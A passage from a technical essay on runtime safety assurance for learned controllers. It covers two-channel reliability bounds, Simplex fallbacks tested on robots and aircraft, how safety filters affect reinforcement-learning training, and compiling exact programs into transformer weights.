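Engineers can estimate p by testing the complex channel on demands drawn at random from real operating conditions. Littlewood and Rushby consider this feasible down to about 1 in 10,000. Even to show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 tests in a row without a failure. If the complex channel is a neural network, they have to restart the count each time they retrain it, although the proof about the fallback still holds.

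The value of q is a judgement. A formal proof, a simple design and a clean test record all lower it. Littlewood and Rushby think values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are credible, and they used 1 in 100, the most cautious, in their example because nobody had experience of assigning such probabilities. They don't set q to zero even for a channel with a valid proof, because its specification may be wrong. If the channel fails even once in final testing, it can no longer be claimed to be perfect and has to be replaced.

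The multiplication also assumes that nothing can defeat both channels at once. To allow for shared problems, Littlewood and Rushby add a term C, the probability that the two channels have a common fault that makes the system certain to fail:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p × q

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which brings the total in the example to about 2 in 100,000. Improving the channels then helps little. If p and q both improved to 1 in 10,000, their product would fall a thousandfold, to 1 in 100 million, but the total would only halve, because C would remain.

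C also covers dependence between an assessor's beliefs about the two channels. An assessor who sees the complex channel fail in testing may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and so trust the simple channel less too. A method by Littlewood and Povyakalo accounts for this without using C. With it, an assessor who is 95% sure that p is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% sure of the same for q, can be at least 85% sure that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 100 million demands. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, a later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the analysis to a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

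### From reactors to vehicles

A reactor protection system waits for rare demands, whereas a learned driver acts all the time and might do something dangerous at any moment. For systems of this kind, Littlewood and Rushby use rates. If the complex controller does something dangerous F times per hour, and the monitor watching it has a probability q of being imperfect, then

rate of undetected failures ≤ M + F × q

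where M is the rate of failures caused by parts that the two share. Suppose a learned driver makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 hours and q is 1 in 1,000. The second term is then one failure per million hours. If the driver and the monitor also share a camera that lets both of them down once every 100,000 hours, the total is eleven failures per million hours, and the camera accounts for ten of them.

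In their analysis, the monitor only has to raise an alarm and another part of the aircraft deals with the consequences, whereas a Simplex system has to recover by itself. The bound therefore applies only if the decision module, the fallback and the model of the physics that connects them are all "perfect", which makes a small q harder to justify.

A monitor can also do harm by acting when it shouldn't. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add up the expected harm from missed dangers and from false alarms. If a false alarm does little harm, as when a warning light makes a pilot check the fuel, the monitor needs only a modest chance of having no faults that cause false alarms. If a false alarm does serious harm, they suggest that the chance of such a fault may have to be as low as 1 in a million, unless testing shows that the fault would rarely have any effect.

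Two incidents show what the formula leaves to the designer's judgement. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel pumps, and the system put the one it judged healthier in charge. That computer had a fault that stopped its commands from reaching the pumps. An independent device measured the fuel level, but another computer ignored its warnings unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this rule to prevent false alarms. Because of the rule, one mistaken definition of a healthy computer disabled both the main system and its backup. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

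On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instruments went blank. A monitor was designed to treat any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as faulty data and reset the system carrying that data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor met its specification, so proving its code correct against that specification would not have prevented the reset.

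Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor should check properties taken directly from the safety case, the written argument that the whole system is safe. On the A340, for instance, a monitor that checked how fuel was distributed among the tanks would have raised the alarm much earlier. They also warn against including the choice of property in q, because a rule such as "more than 40 degrees per second means bad data" works in most situations but fails in others, so it has its own failure rate.

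### A service record: the F-16

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has been in service for twelve years. It resembles Simplex in that a complex and fallible controller, here a human pilot, flies the aircraft until a fixed manoeuvre takes over. Because it backs up a human, we can't tell from its record how well a fallback copes with a neural network's mistakes. The system relies on GPS and a digital terrain map, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory.

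Flight testing began in 2009, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The US Air Force started fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. By May 2020 it was on more than 600 aircraft and had saved 10 pilots and 9 F-16s by Lockheed Martin's count, which Defence Blog reproduced. By December 2026 the count was at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to the head of the company's Israeli division, as reported in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

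Before the system entered service, the Air Force expected it to save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the remaining life of the F-16, DefenceTalk reported. The system has already saved more people than that and nearly as many aircraft, though the latest count may include other countries' F-16s. It saved about 1.6 aircraft a year up to May 2020 and about 0.5 a year since then. The drop could reflect less flying, better training or slow reporting.

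These totals include only successes. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of times the system should have acted but didn't, and judging its drawbacks fairly would require the number of unnecessary recoveries. Pilots can override the system, so some may also have cancelled recoveries they didn't want.

Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths but only 26% of aircraft losses to flight into terrain. Even a perfect ground-collision system would therefore prevent three quarters of the pilot deaths and about a quarter of the aircraft losses, because the rest have causes it doesn't address.

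Auto GCAS has also been on the F-35 since 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy will add it to its Super Hornets and Growlers. Lockheed Martin writes that it has "been proven in the F-16", but the public evidence for it comes from flight tests and years of use, so it is best described as tested.

### Tests on a delivery robot

Jäger and colleagues built a delivery robot with a fallback that is proved safe only for simplified equations. They tested it with reversed steering on real circular tracks and counted how often the fallback intervened and how often the robot still strayed beyond the permitted 1 m. They tried two fallbacks, separately and together, on three curves. Adding up their counts gives the following totals.

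| Look-ahead | Interventions | Times beyond 1 m | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The proof requires a look-ahead of only 0.05 seconds, or one control step. With that setting, the robot broke the limit 27 times in 48 interventions. The proof was valid for its equations, but the fallback on the real robot was imperfect in Littlewood and Rushby's sense. They distinguish proof from perfection because of such gaps.

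Under their rules, a single failure ends the claim of perfection. Jäger and colleagues instead lengthened the look-ahead until the failures stopped. Seventy interventions without a failure are good evidence, but if each counts as an independent trial, they show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 4% would fail under the same conditions. This figure is a failure rate, not a probability of imperfection, so it can't be used as q in the two-channel bound. The problem with the two shutdown programs also applies here, because the bends that defeat the learned driver may be the hardest for the fallback.

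The robot's results give some reason to worry about this. Recovery generally took longer on tighter curves. On the urban course with the learned driver, the fallback had to intervene only at the last sharp bend.

All three failures at the 0.5-second setting occurred in the 43 interventions where the robot used both fallbacks. There were none in the 86 interventions where it used only one. The failures happened when the decision module switched directly to the faster fallback during a recovery. In theory, combining the fallbacks does not reduce safety, but it reduced the safety margin on the real robot.

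The fallback interrupted the learned driver only briefly, with none of its three interventions lasting more than 1.05 seconds. This count excludes interventions at the start and end of the course, which Jäger and colleagues attribute to jumps in the planned path. Recovery from the deliberate steering faults took longer, with averages between 2 and 13 seconds for a single fallback at the longest look-ahead. Without comparison runs with the fallback switched off, we cannot tell how many of the three interventions with the learned driver prevented a violation.

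### Tests on a pendulum and a rover

In the pendulum demonstration by Nesti and colleagues, a strong push started to topple the pole, the monitor switched to the simpler controller, and the neural network took over again once the pole was steady. This shows that the mechanism works, but gives no failure rate.

Nesti and colleagues tested the pendulum's fallback but did not verify it. They varied their model's parameters by 5%, sampled states along the edge of the region from which the fallback should recover, and found none from which it couldn't. They note that sampling gives no absolute guarantee. A guarantee would also require the monitor to check where the network's next command would take the pole. Their monitor checks only where the pole is now, because predicting the next state would have used scarce computing time. They relied on the estimated region being much smaller than the true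 one, and skipping the prediction caused no trouble in their experiments.

The network also had to respond within 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 measured responses took 3.976 milliseconds. The monitor checks for late responses too, so on a slightly slower computer the fallback might have to take over even when the network's commands were good.

In the second demonstration, a neural network drove a rover along a 20-metre course through corridors with two turns. The monitor limited the rover to 1.5 m/s near an obstacle and 1 m/s when it was closer still. Closest of all, it stopped the rover until a person gave permission to continue. Nesti and colleagues chose the speed limits by experiment, because the wheels slid on the smooth floor, so this fallback is also only tested. They tried it in four situations:

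- With the rover heading for a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s, the monitor stopped it without a collision.
- In a normal run, the monitor never affected the driving, because the network can't ask for more than 1 m/s.
- When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within 0.1 seconds.
- When a simulated attack doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor slowed the rover in the turns and briefly on the straight, and it finished without a safety stop.

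The rover also shows how a safety argument can depend on the learned controller. The corridor was only about two metres wide, so large safety zones at the sides would have caused many unnecessary stops. Nesti and colleagues made the side zones smaller because they reasoned that the network could never drive faster than 1 m/s. The simulated attack exceeded that limit. The rover still got through, but the reasoning behind the smaller zones no longer applied. A fallback meant to protect against any command has to be designed for everything the motors can do.

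The network and the monitor also use the same three distances, calculated from one laser scanner. If the scanner missed a glass door, for example, neither would react to it. In Littlewood and Rushby's formula, such a failure belongs in M, and improving the monitor's code wouldn't reduce it.

### Simulated driving

Researchers can run far more trials in simulation than on a real machine, and can include situations too dangerous to stage. Chen, Sun and colleagues used simulation in *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (2021) to test Simplex-Drive, a design for cars that change lanes in dense traffic. A neural network trained by trial and error does the normal driving. The fallback controller is proven safe and uses velocity obstacles, the sets of speeds and directions that would lead to a collision with another moving vehicle. Chen and colleagues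 also verified the switch between the two controllers. They report that the car always stayed safe in their simulations, even when the network steered it towards danger, and that the design did not sacrifice driving performance.

Simplex-Drive thus has a stronger proof than the rover but weaker evidence about the physical world. How much its perfect record in simulation adds depends on how the simulator was built. If the simulator uses the same equations as the proof, the proof already implies a perfect record, and the test mainly checks for programming mistakes. Jäger and colleagues also had a perfect record in simulation before their robot left its path on a real track.

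A more realistic simulator narrows the gap. The one Jäger and colleagues used correctly showed that a look-ahead of one step was far too short, but it also suggested that 0.5 seconds would be enough. At that setting, with both fallbacks in use, the simulated robot stayed within 0.894 m of its path through 28 interventions, whereas the real robot broke the 1 m limit 3 times in 43, on different tracks. The simulator may have underestimated how far the robot would stray, or 28 interventions may have been too few to reveal a failure. At the real robot's failure rate, 28 interventions would pass without a failure about one time in eight.

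## What happens when a network is trained with a safety filter in place?

Many learned controllers train by trial and error, and on a real machine an error can mean a crash. Leaving the safety filter on during training prevents this without weakening the filter's guarantee, but it also affects what the network learns. The filter can block part of the gradient, and it can correct mistakes so reliably that the network never learns to avoid them.

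### How a filter removes part of the gradient

Suppose a network outputs a list of numbers u, such as commands for two motors, and a filter enforces the limit a · u ≤ b. Here a is a fixed list of numbers and b is a fixed number. The permitted outputs fill one side of a flat boundary, which mathematicians call a half-space, and a points straight out across that boundary. If u breaks the limit, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted output, which lies directly back along a:

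P(u) = u − ta

This point has to lie on the boundary, so a · (u − ta) = b. Solving for t gives t = (a · u − b)/‖a‖², and therefore

P(u) = u − a (a · u − b)/‖a‖²

To train the network, we need to know how the filter's output responds to a small change in its input. The Jacobian is the matrix that lists these responses. A small change d in u changes a · u by a · d, so it changes P(u) by d − a (a · d)/‖a‖². The Jacobian is therefore

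J = I − aaᵀ/‖a‖²

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers unchanged, and aaᵀ is the matrix with aᵢaⱼ in row i and column j. (If u obeys the limit, the filter does nothing and J is just I.) Multiplying J by a gives zero, because moving the proposal straight towards the boundary or away from it doesn't change what comes out of the filter.

During training, the gradient passes back through the same matrix, J. For the limit u₁ ≤ 1, a is (1, 0), so J sets the first component of the gradient to zero and leaves the second unchanged. An output gradient of (−2, 1) therefore reaches the network as (0, 1).

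The −2 means that the loss would fall if the first number rose. The limit forbids that, so the network loses nothing useful when the −2 is removed. But a gradient of (2, 1) also reaches the network as (0, 1), even though the loss would fall if the first number came down. If the network proposes (3, 0), training then lowers the second number and leaves the first at 3, unless other training examples move it. At a corner, where the filter limits both numbers at once, none of the gradient reaches the network.

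### Different proposals, same action

In reinforcement learning, a controller receives a reward after each action, and training aims to maximise its return, the total reward over a run. Many methods also train a second network, the critic, to predict the return from taking a given action in a given state. They then shift the controller's proposals towards actions with higher predicted returns.

With the limit u₁ ≤ 1, the filter changes the proposals (1.1, 0) and (50, 0) to the same action, (1, 0). Both proposals therefore lead to the same next state and reward, so an accurate critic rates them equally, and the controller gets no signal that 1.1 is closer to being safe. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

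Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of connecting the filter. It can sit outside the controller, treated as part of the environment, in which case the critic rates the proposed actions and aliasing makes its ratings flat. Or it can be the controller's last layer, a differentiable constraint layer, so that the critic rates only executed actions and the gradient passes back through J. The best achievable return is the same either way. For one family of methods, which choose actions partly at random and use a critic that rates only states, they prove that the training steps are also identical.

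The two designs differ for controllers that always propose the same action in the same state. J removes part of the gradient every time the filter acts. A critic's ratings are flat only if the critic is perfectly accurate, so a real critic's errors may leave enough slope to move the proposals back to safety.

### Penalties for corrections

The usual remedy is to penalise the controller for needing correction by adding w‖u − P(u)‖² to the training loss, where w sets the penalty's strength. For the half-space, the gradient of this penalty is 2w(a · u − b)a/‖a‖², which points along a, the direction that J removes. For the proposal (3, 0) and the limit u₁ ≤ 1, the gradient is (4w, 0), so gradient descent moves the first number back towards 1.

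If the penalty is added directly to the controller's loss, its push on proposals fades to zero at the boundary of the permitted set, so it doesn't move them into the interior, where the best action may be. Subtracting the penalty from the reward avoids this problem because the critic then also predicts future corrections. Markgraf and colleagues obtained the same benefit for constraint layers by training a separate "penalty critic" to predict the total of future corrections.

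These methods were tested on four simulated tasks, with seven training runs for each. The table gives mean returns for a method called TD3; returns closer to zero are better. The last two columns use whichever remedy and penalty strength scored best, so they slightly overstate performance.

| Task | Filter outside | Constraint layer | Outside, with penalty | Layer, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
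| Balancing a pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −7.5 |
| Steadying a quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −44.3 |
| Navigating around obstacles | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 |
| Running a building's battery and heat pump | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −12.6 |

The constraint layer did clearly worse than the outside filter on three of the four tasks when no remedy was used, and some of its training runs never converged. Adding a remedy let it match or beat the outside filter, but training took 3 to 12 times as long. Markgraf and colleagues expect faster layers, such as Πnet, to shorten training. The penalty critic worked best on every task except navigation, where the best route passes close to the obstacles and a push to the boundary is enough.

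Too strong a penalty can make a controller avoid corrections at the expense of its task. On the pendulum with the strongest penalty, an outside filter never had to intervene, but the mean return fell from −11.5 to −45.5.

### When agents come to depend on the filter

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tested whether controllers trained by reinforcement learning (agents) could work without their safety filters. They trained 880 agents in 88 set-ups, with ten random seeds for each set-up, then tested each agent 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

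The main task was docking a spacecraft. It started at rest, 100 to 150 metres from its target, and had to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 m/s. The filter enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached, from about 0.41 m/s at 100 metres to 0.24 m/s at 20 metres, so an agent could obey the filter and still arrive too fast.

Hamilton and colleagues compared filters that switch to a fallback, as in Simplex, with filters that make a small correction using barrier functions. They tested two versions of each, one that checked the state against a predefined recoverable set and one that simulated the fallback at every step. The table shows the results for docking in two dimensions with PPO, a popular training method. The last column gives the number of time steps per run in which the agent broke a safety limit with the filter off.

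| Filter during training | Penalty for interventions | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Unsafe steps, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, predefined set | no | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Switching, predefined set | yes | 88% | 89% | 1 |
| Switching, simulated | no | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Switching, simulated | yes | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Correcting, predefined set | no | 96% | 23% | 127 |
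| Correcting, predefined set | yes | 93% | 80% | 153 |
| Correcting, simulated | no | 96% | 19% | 115 |
| Correcting, simulated | yes | 95% | 77% | 156 |

Only agents trained with both a penalty and the switching filter that uses a predefined set docked well and almost always kept to the limits without the filter. Even these agents broke a limit about once per run, so the filter still has to stay on. Agents trained with the same filter but no penalty usually docked, but they exceeded the speed limit for most of the approach.

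Hamilton and colleagues conclude that this kind of filter is the best for training. They suggest that a switching filter leaves the agent free until the last moment, so the agent experiences more varied situations, while a correcting filter intervenes earlier. The ranking of the filters is less certain than the finding that agents come to depend on them. Four groups of agents that trained with no filter, but with a penalty for breaking the limits, docked by themselves in 68%, 69%, 76% and 93% of tests, although their training set-ups appear to have been the same. Differences of that size between filters could therefore be chance. The fall from 92% to 34% is much stronger evidence of dependence, because it comes from testing the same agents with and without their filter.

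In the three-dimensional docking task, the penalty prevented most of the agents' dependence on three of the four filters. Agents trained with the penalty and one of those three filters docked in 89% to 93% of tests with the filter off. The fourth, a correcting filter that used simulation, intervened at nearly every step. Agents trained without it docked in 80% of tests with it off and in 3% with it on.

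Hamilton and colleagues also report that PPO benefits more from filtering than SAC, another training method. Their SAC agents rarely docked in any set-up, and the rewards were designed with PPO in mind, so the docking tests are weak evidence about SAC.

### A drone that flies well only with its filter

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) found similar dependence in a simulated quadrotor that had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, inside limits 5% smaller than the figure. At each step, the filter looked for a 20-step plan that ended in a safe set and changed the proposed command as little as possible. They also penalised corrections, with a strength α, and started training runs only from states where the filter could find a plan. The maximum return was 250.

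| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Training steps outside the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, best penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

The controllers that trained without a filter followed the path less closely once the filter was on, partly because they could no longer cross the limits. Those that trained with the filter and a weak penalty could hardly fly without it. A penalty ten times stronger than the best one lowered return by only 3.4 points with the filter on, and removed the drop in average return when it was off. However, every group of controllers broke the limits when the filter was off.

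Filtering nearly eliminated violations during training. A few remained because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had softened the limits so that the filter could always find an answer. Each training step took about five times as long, but the controllers needed fewer steps to learn. Controllers trained with the filter also flew more smoothly, with less chattering than those trained with neither a filter nor a penalty.

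On a real drone, training with the filter raised the average return over five flights from 263.5 to 316.1, out of a possible 375. But controllers trained without the filter but with a penalty for violations reached 311.7. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't require filtering during training, although filtering did reduce the number of training violations.

A learned controller's dependence on its filter also weakens the two-channel bound, which multiplies p, the rate at which the controller fails, by q, the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. If the controller nearly always fails without its filter, p is close to 1 and the bound is little better than q alone. Measuring p with the filter on would miss these failures.

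### Recording the proposed or the executed action

When a filter changes an action, the training program can record either the network's proposal or the action executed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the critic on the executed action, because that action produced the outcome. If the program records the proposal instead, an unsafe proposal gets credit for the filter's safe action. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, however, write that some methods have to record the proposal.

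The filter's effect depends on the training method. PPO, an on-policy method, learns by making the current controller's successful choices more likely, but an action the filter substituted wasn't the controller's choice. When Hamilton and colleagues recorded the substituted actions for training, their PPO agents docked in no more than 3% of tests. Off-policy methods, such as SAC and TD3, can also learn from actions the current controller didn't choose, so they can use either the controller's original action or the filter's substitute.

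An off-policy method can still produce a controller that is unsafe without its filter if it records only executed actions. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, trained controllers to balance a pendulum with one on-policy and one off-policy method. In one version, a fallback replaced every unrecoverable action, and training used only the replacement. In the other, training used the unrecoverable proposal with a large penalty, and the fallback then ended the run safely. After a million training steps, they tested each controller without a filter from 1,000 starting states. With both methods, the controllers trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 tests, usually within about 15 steps. The controllers trained with penalties never did so in 500 steps.

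This experiment changed both the recorded action and the penalty, so it doesn't show which was responsible. Hamilton and colleagues' pendulum agents balanced well without their filter even after training without a penalty, as long as training recorded the actions they proposed. Their SAC agents also balanced well after training on executed actions. The harm from filtering therefore seems to depend on the method and the task.

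*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) takes a newer approach. It records the executed actions, has the critic rate only those, and trains the controller to imitate the best of them. All of these actions passed the filter, so a perfect imitator would satisfy every constraint it can sense. The aim is to run the controller without its filter, but a real network imitates imperfectly, so removing the filter also removes the guarantee.

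### Does filtering limit the best possible performance?

Engineers often assume that a safety filter costs performance. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a sufficiently permissive filter doesn't reduce the best achievable return. They start from the largest possible recoverable set, which contains every state from which some controller could keep the system safe forever. A perfect filter then has two properties:

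- Whatever the controller proposes, the executed action is certain to keep the system in this set.
- If the proposed action is already certain to do so, the filter leaves it unchanged.

The theorem assumes that such a filter exists, that every training run starts in the set, that the rewards are bounded, and that the physics, the rewards and the filter don't change over time. It compares the filtered controller with the best controller that never takes an unsafe action.

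Let V(s) be the best achievable return from state s, r the reward for an action, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If the controller may choose only safe actions, then

V(s) = max over safe actions a of [r(s, a) + γ E V(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and E takes the average over chance events. If the controller may propose anything and the filter turns proposal a into φ(s, a), then

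V(s) = max over all actions a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′)]

where s′ is now the state that follows the executed action. The first property of a perfect filter ensures that φ(s, a) is always safe. The second ensures that the controller can obtain any safe action by proposing it. Both maximums therefore cover exactly the same executed actions, so the two equations are the same. Each has only one solution, because γ is less than 1 and the rewards are bounded, so the best achievable returns are equal. The proof also shows that a filtered controller within some distance ε of the best filtered return is within ε of the best safe return.

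Oh and colleagues trained a simulated robot car with safety filters on two tasks, reaching a goal between pillars and circling inside a square wall. One filter simulated the proposed action followed by a learned fallback, and accepted the action only if the car came to a safe stop within 100 steps. It prevented every violation in all five training runs of each task, and the final return matched or exceeded that of agents trained without a filter. A second filter used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe, and it allowed some violations.

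The theorem concerns the best controller that exists, not the one that training finds, so it is consistent with the evidence of training problems. A training method that would converge without the filter also converges with it, but many methods aren't guaranteed to converge when they use neural networks. Markgraf and colleagues proved that their two designs have the same best return, but the constraint layer still failed to converge in several runs.

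Few filters are perfect. In the example of the car approaching a wall, a Simplex decision module that predicts the next state exactly is perfect if 6 m/s² is the hardest the car can brake. The barrier filter with α = 1 is not perfect. When the car is moving at 20 m/s and is 43.3 m from the wall, the filter makes the car brake at 3 m/s², although it could safely accelerate for one more step. An imperfect filter can lower the best possible return, because the controller can never carry out the safe actions that the filter rejects.

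The theorem also covers only systems that keep the filter on, so an optimal controller can still depend on the filter. For example, it could propose full acceleration towards the wall at every step if the filter always turned this into the right amount of braking. Penalizing corrections discourages this dependence, and in theory it need not reduce returns, because the controller could propose the corrected action itself and receive the same reward. In practice, strong penalties reduced the returns of both the pendulum and the drone.

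Two recent designs leave safety to the filter. In *FAITH* (2026), the controller's reward contains no safety term, and the controller adapts to the filter by training through it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) stresses that the controller must be used with the same filter it was trained with, because it has learned to work with that particular filter. An engineer who later installs a filter with a stronger guarantee may therefore have to retrain the controller to keep its performance. Both designs use learned filters, which only approximate a perfect one.

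### Neural Simplex: retraining after each takeover

A takeover by the fallback reveals a situation that the learned controller handles badly. In the original Simplex design, the fallback then stayed in control until someone re-enabled the complex controller. Phan and colleagues designed Neural Simplex to use the time after a takeover to correct the learned controller and then give it another chance:

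1. The learned controller acts until it proposes an action that would leave the recoverable set.
2. The decision module rejects the action and gives control to the fallback.
3. While the fallback is in control, the learned controller keeps making proposals that the system doesn't carry out. A simulation works out where each one would have led.
4. The results join a store of training examples, with a large penalty for unrecoverable proposals, and reinforcement learning updates the controller at every step.
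5. When the system is far enough from danger, the learned controller takes over again.

As in any Simplex system, safety doesn't depend on the learned controller, so if retraining makes it worse, the fallback just takes over again.

Phan and colleagues prefer this to training the controller to copy the fallback, which might make it equally slow and cautious. They got better results by adding random noise to the recorded proposals and by also collecting examples while the learned controller was in control. They kept the examples from the original training too, so that new experience replaced old gradually.

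In a test of the design, a simulated rover had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. Its fallback brakes to a stop, turns to a safe heading and drives on. The learned controller regains control only when the rover is far enough from every obstacle that no takeover could be necessary for the next four time steps. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and controlled the rover for a total of 70,974 steps, with one update per step.

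Phan and colleagues ran the controller by itself from the same 1,000 starting points before and after retraining. Runs with an unrecoverable action fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates, presumably because the updates concentrated on situations the rover had met. After the first 20,000 updates, however, 79 runs still had an unrecoverable action, more runs timed out, and the average return was slightly worse than before retraining.

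The second test was an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin is dangerous and the controller can't remove it, so the fallback switches the pump off. Phan and colleagues deliberately gave the controller too little initial training, which left it more room to improve than a better-trained controller would have had. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. On its own, the original controller proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs, while the retrained controller did so in none.

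Retraining should lower p, but an engineer would have to stop the updates and test the final version before using the two-channel bound. Neural Simplex also relies on its simulation both to decide when the fallback must take over and to predict what the rejected actions would have done. If the simulation underestimated a patient's response to insulin, the fallback could switch the pump off too late, and retraining could reward the doses that caused the problem. Phan and colleagues left such differences between the simulation and the real system to future work.

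## Can an exact program be written into a neural network's weights?

A compiled module is part of a network's weights, unlike fallback controllers and safety filters, which act on the network's output. Most research on compiled modules uses the transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models.

### What a transformer's weights do

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or groups of digits. It gives each token a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer has two parts and adds its results to that list, where later layers can read them.

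The first part, attention, carries information between tokens. For each token, an attention head uses its weights to calculate three short lists from the residual stream: a query q, a key k and a value v. The score of token j for token i is qᵢ · kⱼ, and token i receives a weighted average of the values:

Σ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ is proportional to e^(qᵢ · kⱼ)

A slightly higher score therefore gives a token a much larger share of the average. In a language model, the average covers only the current token and the ones before it. A layer usually has many heads, each with its own weights.

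The second part, the feed-forward part, handles one token at a time. It multiplies the residual stream by a table of weights, applies a simple function to each result and multiplies the outputs by another table. One common function is relu(a) = max(0, a), which replaces negative numbers with zero. After the last layer, a final table turns the residual stream into a score for every possible next token. The model adds a high-scoring token to the text and repeats the process.

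### Compiling a counting program

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose instructions correspond to operations that a transformer's parts can perform. Lindner and colleagues then built Tracr (2023), a compiler that translates RASP programs into transformer weights.

Here is a RASP program that counts how often each letter has appeared so far:

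`same = select(tokens, tokens, ==)`
`count = selector_width(same)`

The first line marks every pair of tokens that hold the same letter, and the second counts the marks for each token. For "hello", the result is 1, 1, 1, 2, 1. An attention head can only take averages, so Tracr has to get the count from an average:

1. The residual stream has one position for each letter. A token starts with a 1 in the position for its own letter and 0 in the others. A special marker goes at the start of the text.
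2. One attention head gets weights that produce a score of, say, 20 between two tokens with the same letter, and 0 between tokens with different letters. The marker always scores 20. Its value is 1, and the value of every letter is 0.
3. If w letters match, they share the average almost equally with the marker, so the result is very close to 1/(1 + w).
4. The feed-forward part converts 1/2 into a count of 1, 1/3 into 2, and so on.

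For the second "l" in "hello", the marker and the two l's each get almost exactly a third of the weight. The "h" and the "e" each get about two billionths as much as an "l", so the average isn't exactly 1/3. But the feed-forward part only has to distinguish 1/3 from 1/2 and 1/4, so this tiny error doesn't matter. Compiled modules generally get exact answers from approximate steps because the possible results are far enough apart for rounding to remove the error.

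Tracr builds a new, small network that contains only the program. As Sah explains, Tracr's method doesn't transfer directly to a modern language model, because it assumes that nothing rescales the residual stream between layers and that the feed-forward parts can add fixed constants. Many modern models break both assumptions.

### Computers made of weights

Compiling each program separately means calculating new weights every time. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023), Giannou, Rajput and colleagues instead compiled a general-purpose computer into a transformer's weights and supplied the program and its data as input. The transformer's output becomes its next input, and each pass through the same weights carries out another step of the program. Giannou and colleagues needed 13 layers for a computer with a small set of instructions. *Loom*, a later looped design, has 8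 layers and keeps its whole state in a table of 155 by 1,024 numbers, so each step takes the same amount of computation however long the program has been running.

In March 2026, Percepta announced on its company blog, *Field Notes* (2026), a transformer that runs C programs for millions of steps. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes how it works. The weights contain an interpreter, which reads a program's instructions and carries them out one at a time. The instructions are in WebAssembly, a simple format into which C and many other languages can be translated. A program that adds 3 and 5 has four instructions: store 3, store 5, add them, and output the result. The transformer writes a record of each step as tokens, including the result, 8.

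A transformer can't erase tokens, so this growing record also serves as its memory. To read memory address i, an attention head has to find the token that stored something there. The token for address j has the key (2j, −j²), and the query is (i, 1), which gives a score of

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

The score is highest when j = i. When i = 3, the scores of addresses 1 to 5 are 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5.

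Each key has only two numbers, so the keys are points on a plane, and the highest-scoring one always lies on their outer boundary. The software tracks this boundary so that it can find the right key without checking every earlier token. The time per step grows only with the logarithm of the record's length. The transformer has 7 layers and only 36 numbers in its residual stream. Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor, and the transformer solved a famously difficult Sudoku in under three minutes.

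Tzamos says the guarantee is universal, meaning that if the compiled Sudoku solver is correct, the transformer's execution of it is correct too. This is the right form for a guarantee, but Tzamos doesn't prove that it holds. It's also unclear how Percepta produced the weights. Tzamos writes both that the model "learns an interpreter" and that Percepta built machinery to generate the weights, and *Loom* lists the weights as "constructed or trained, unspecified".

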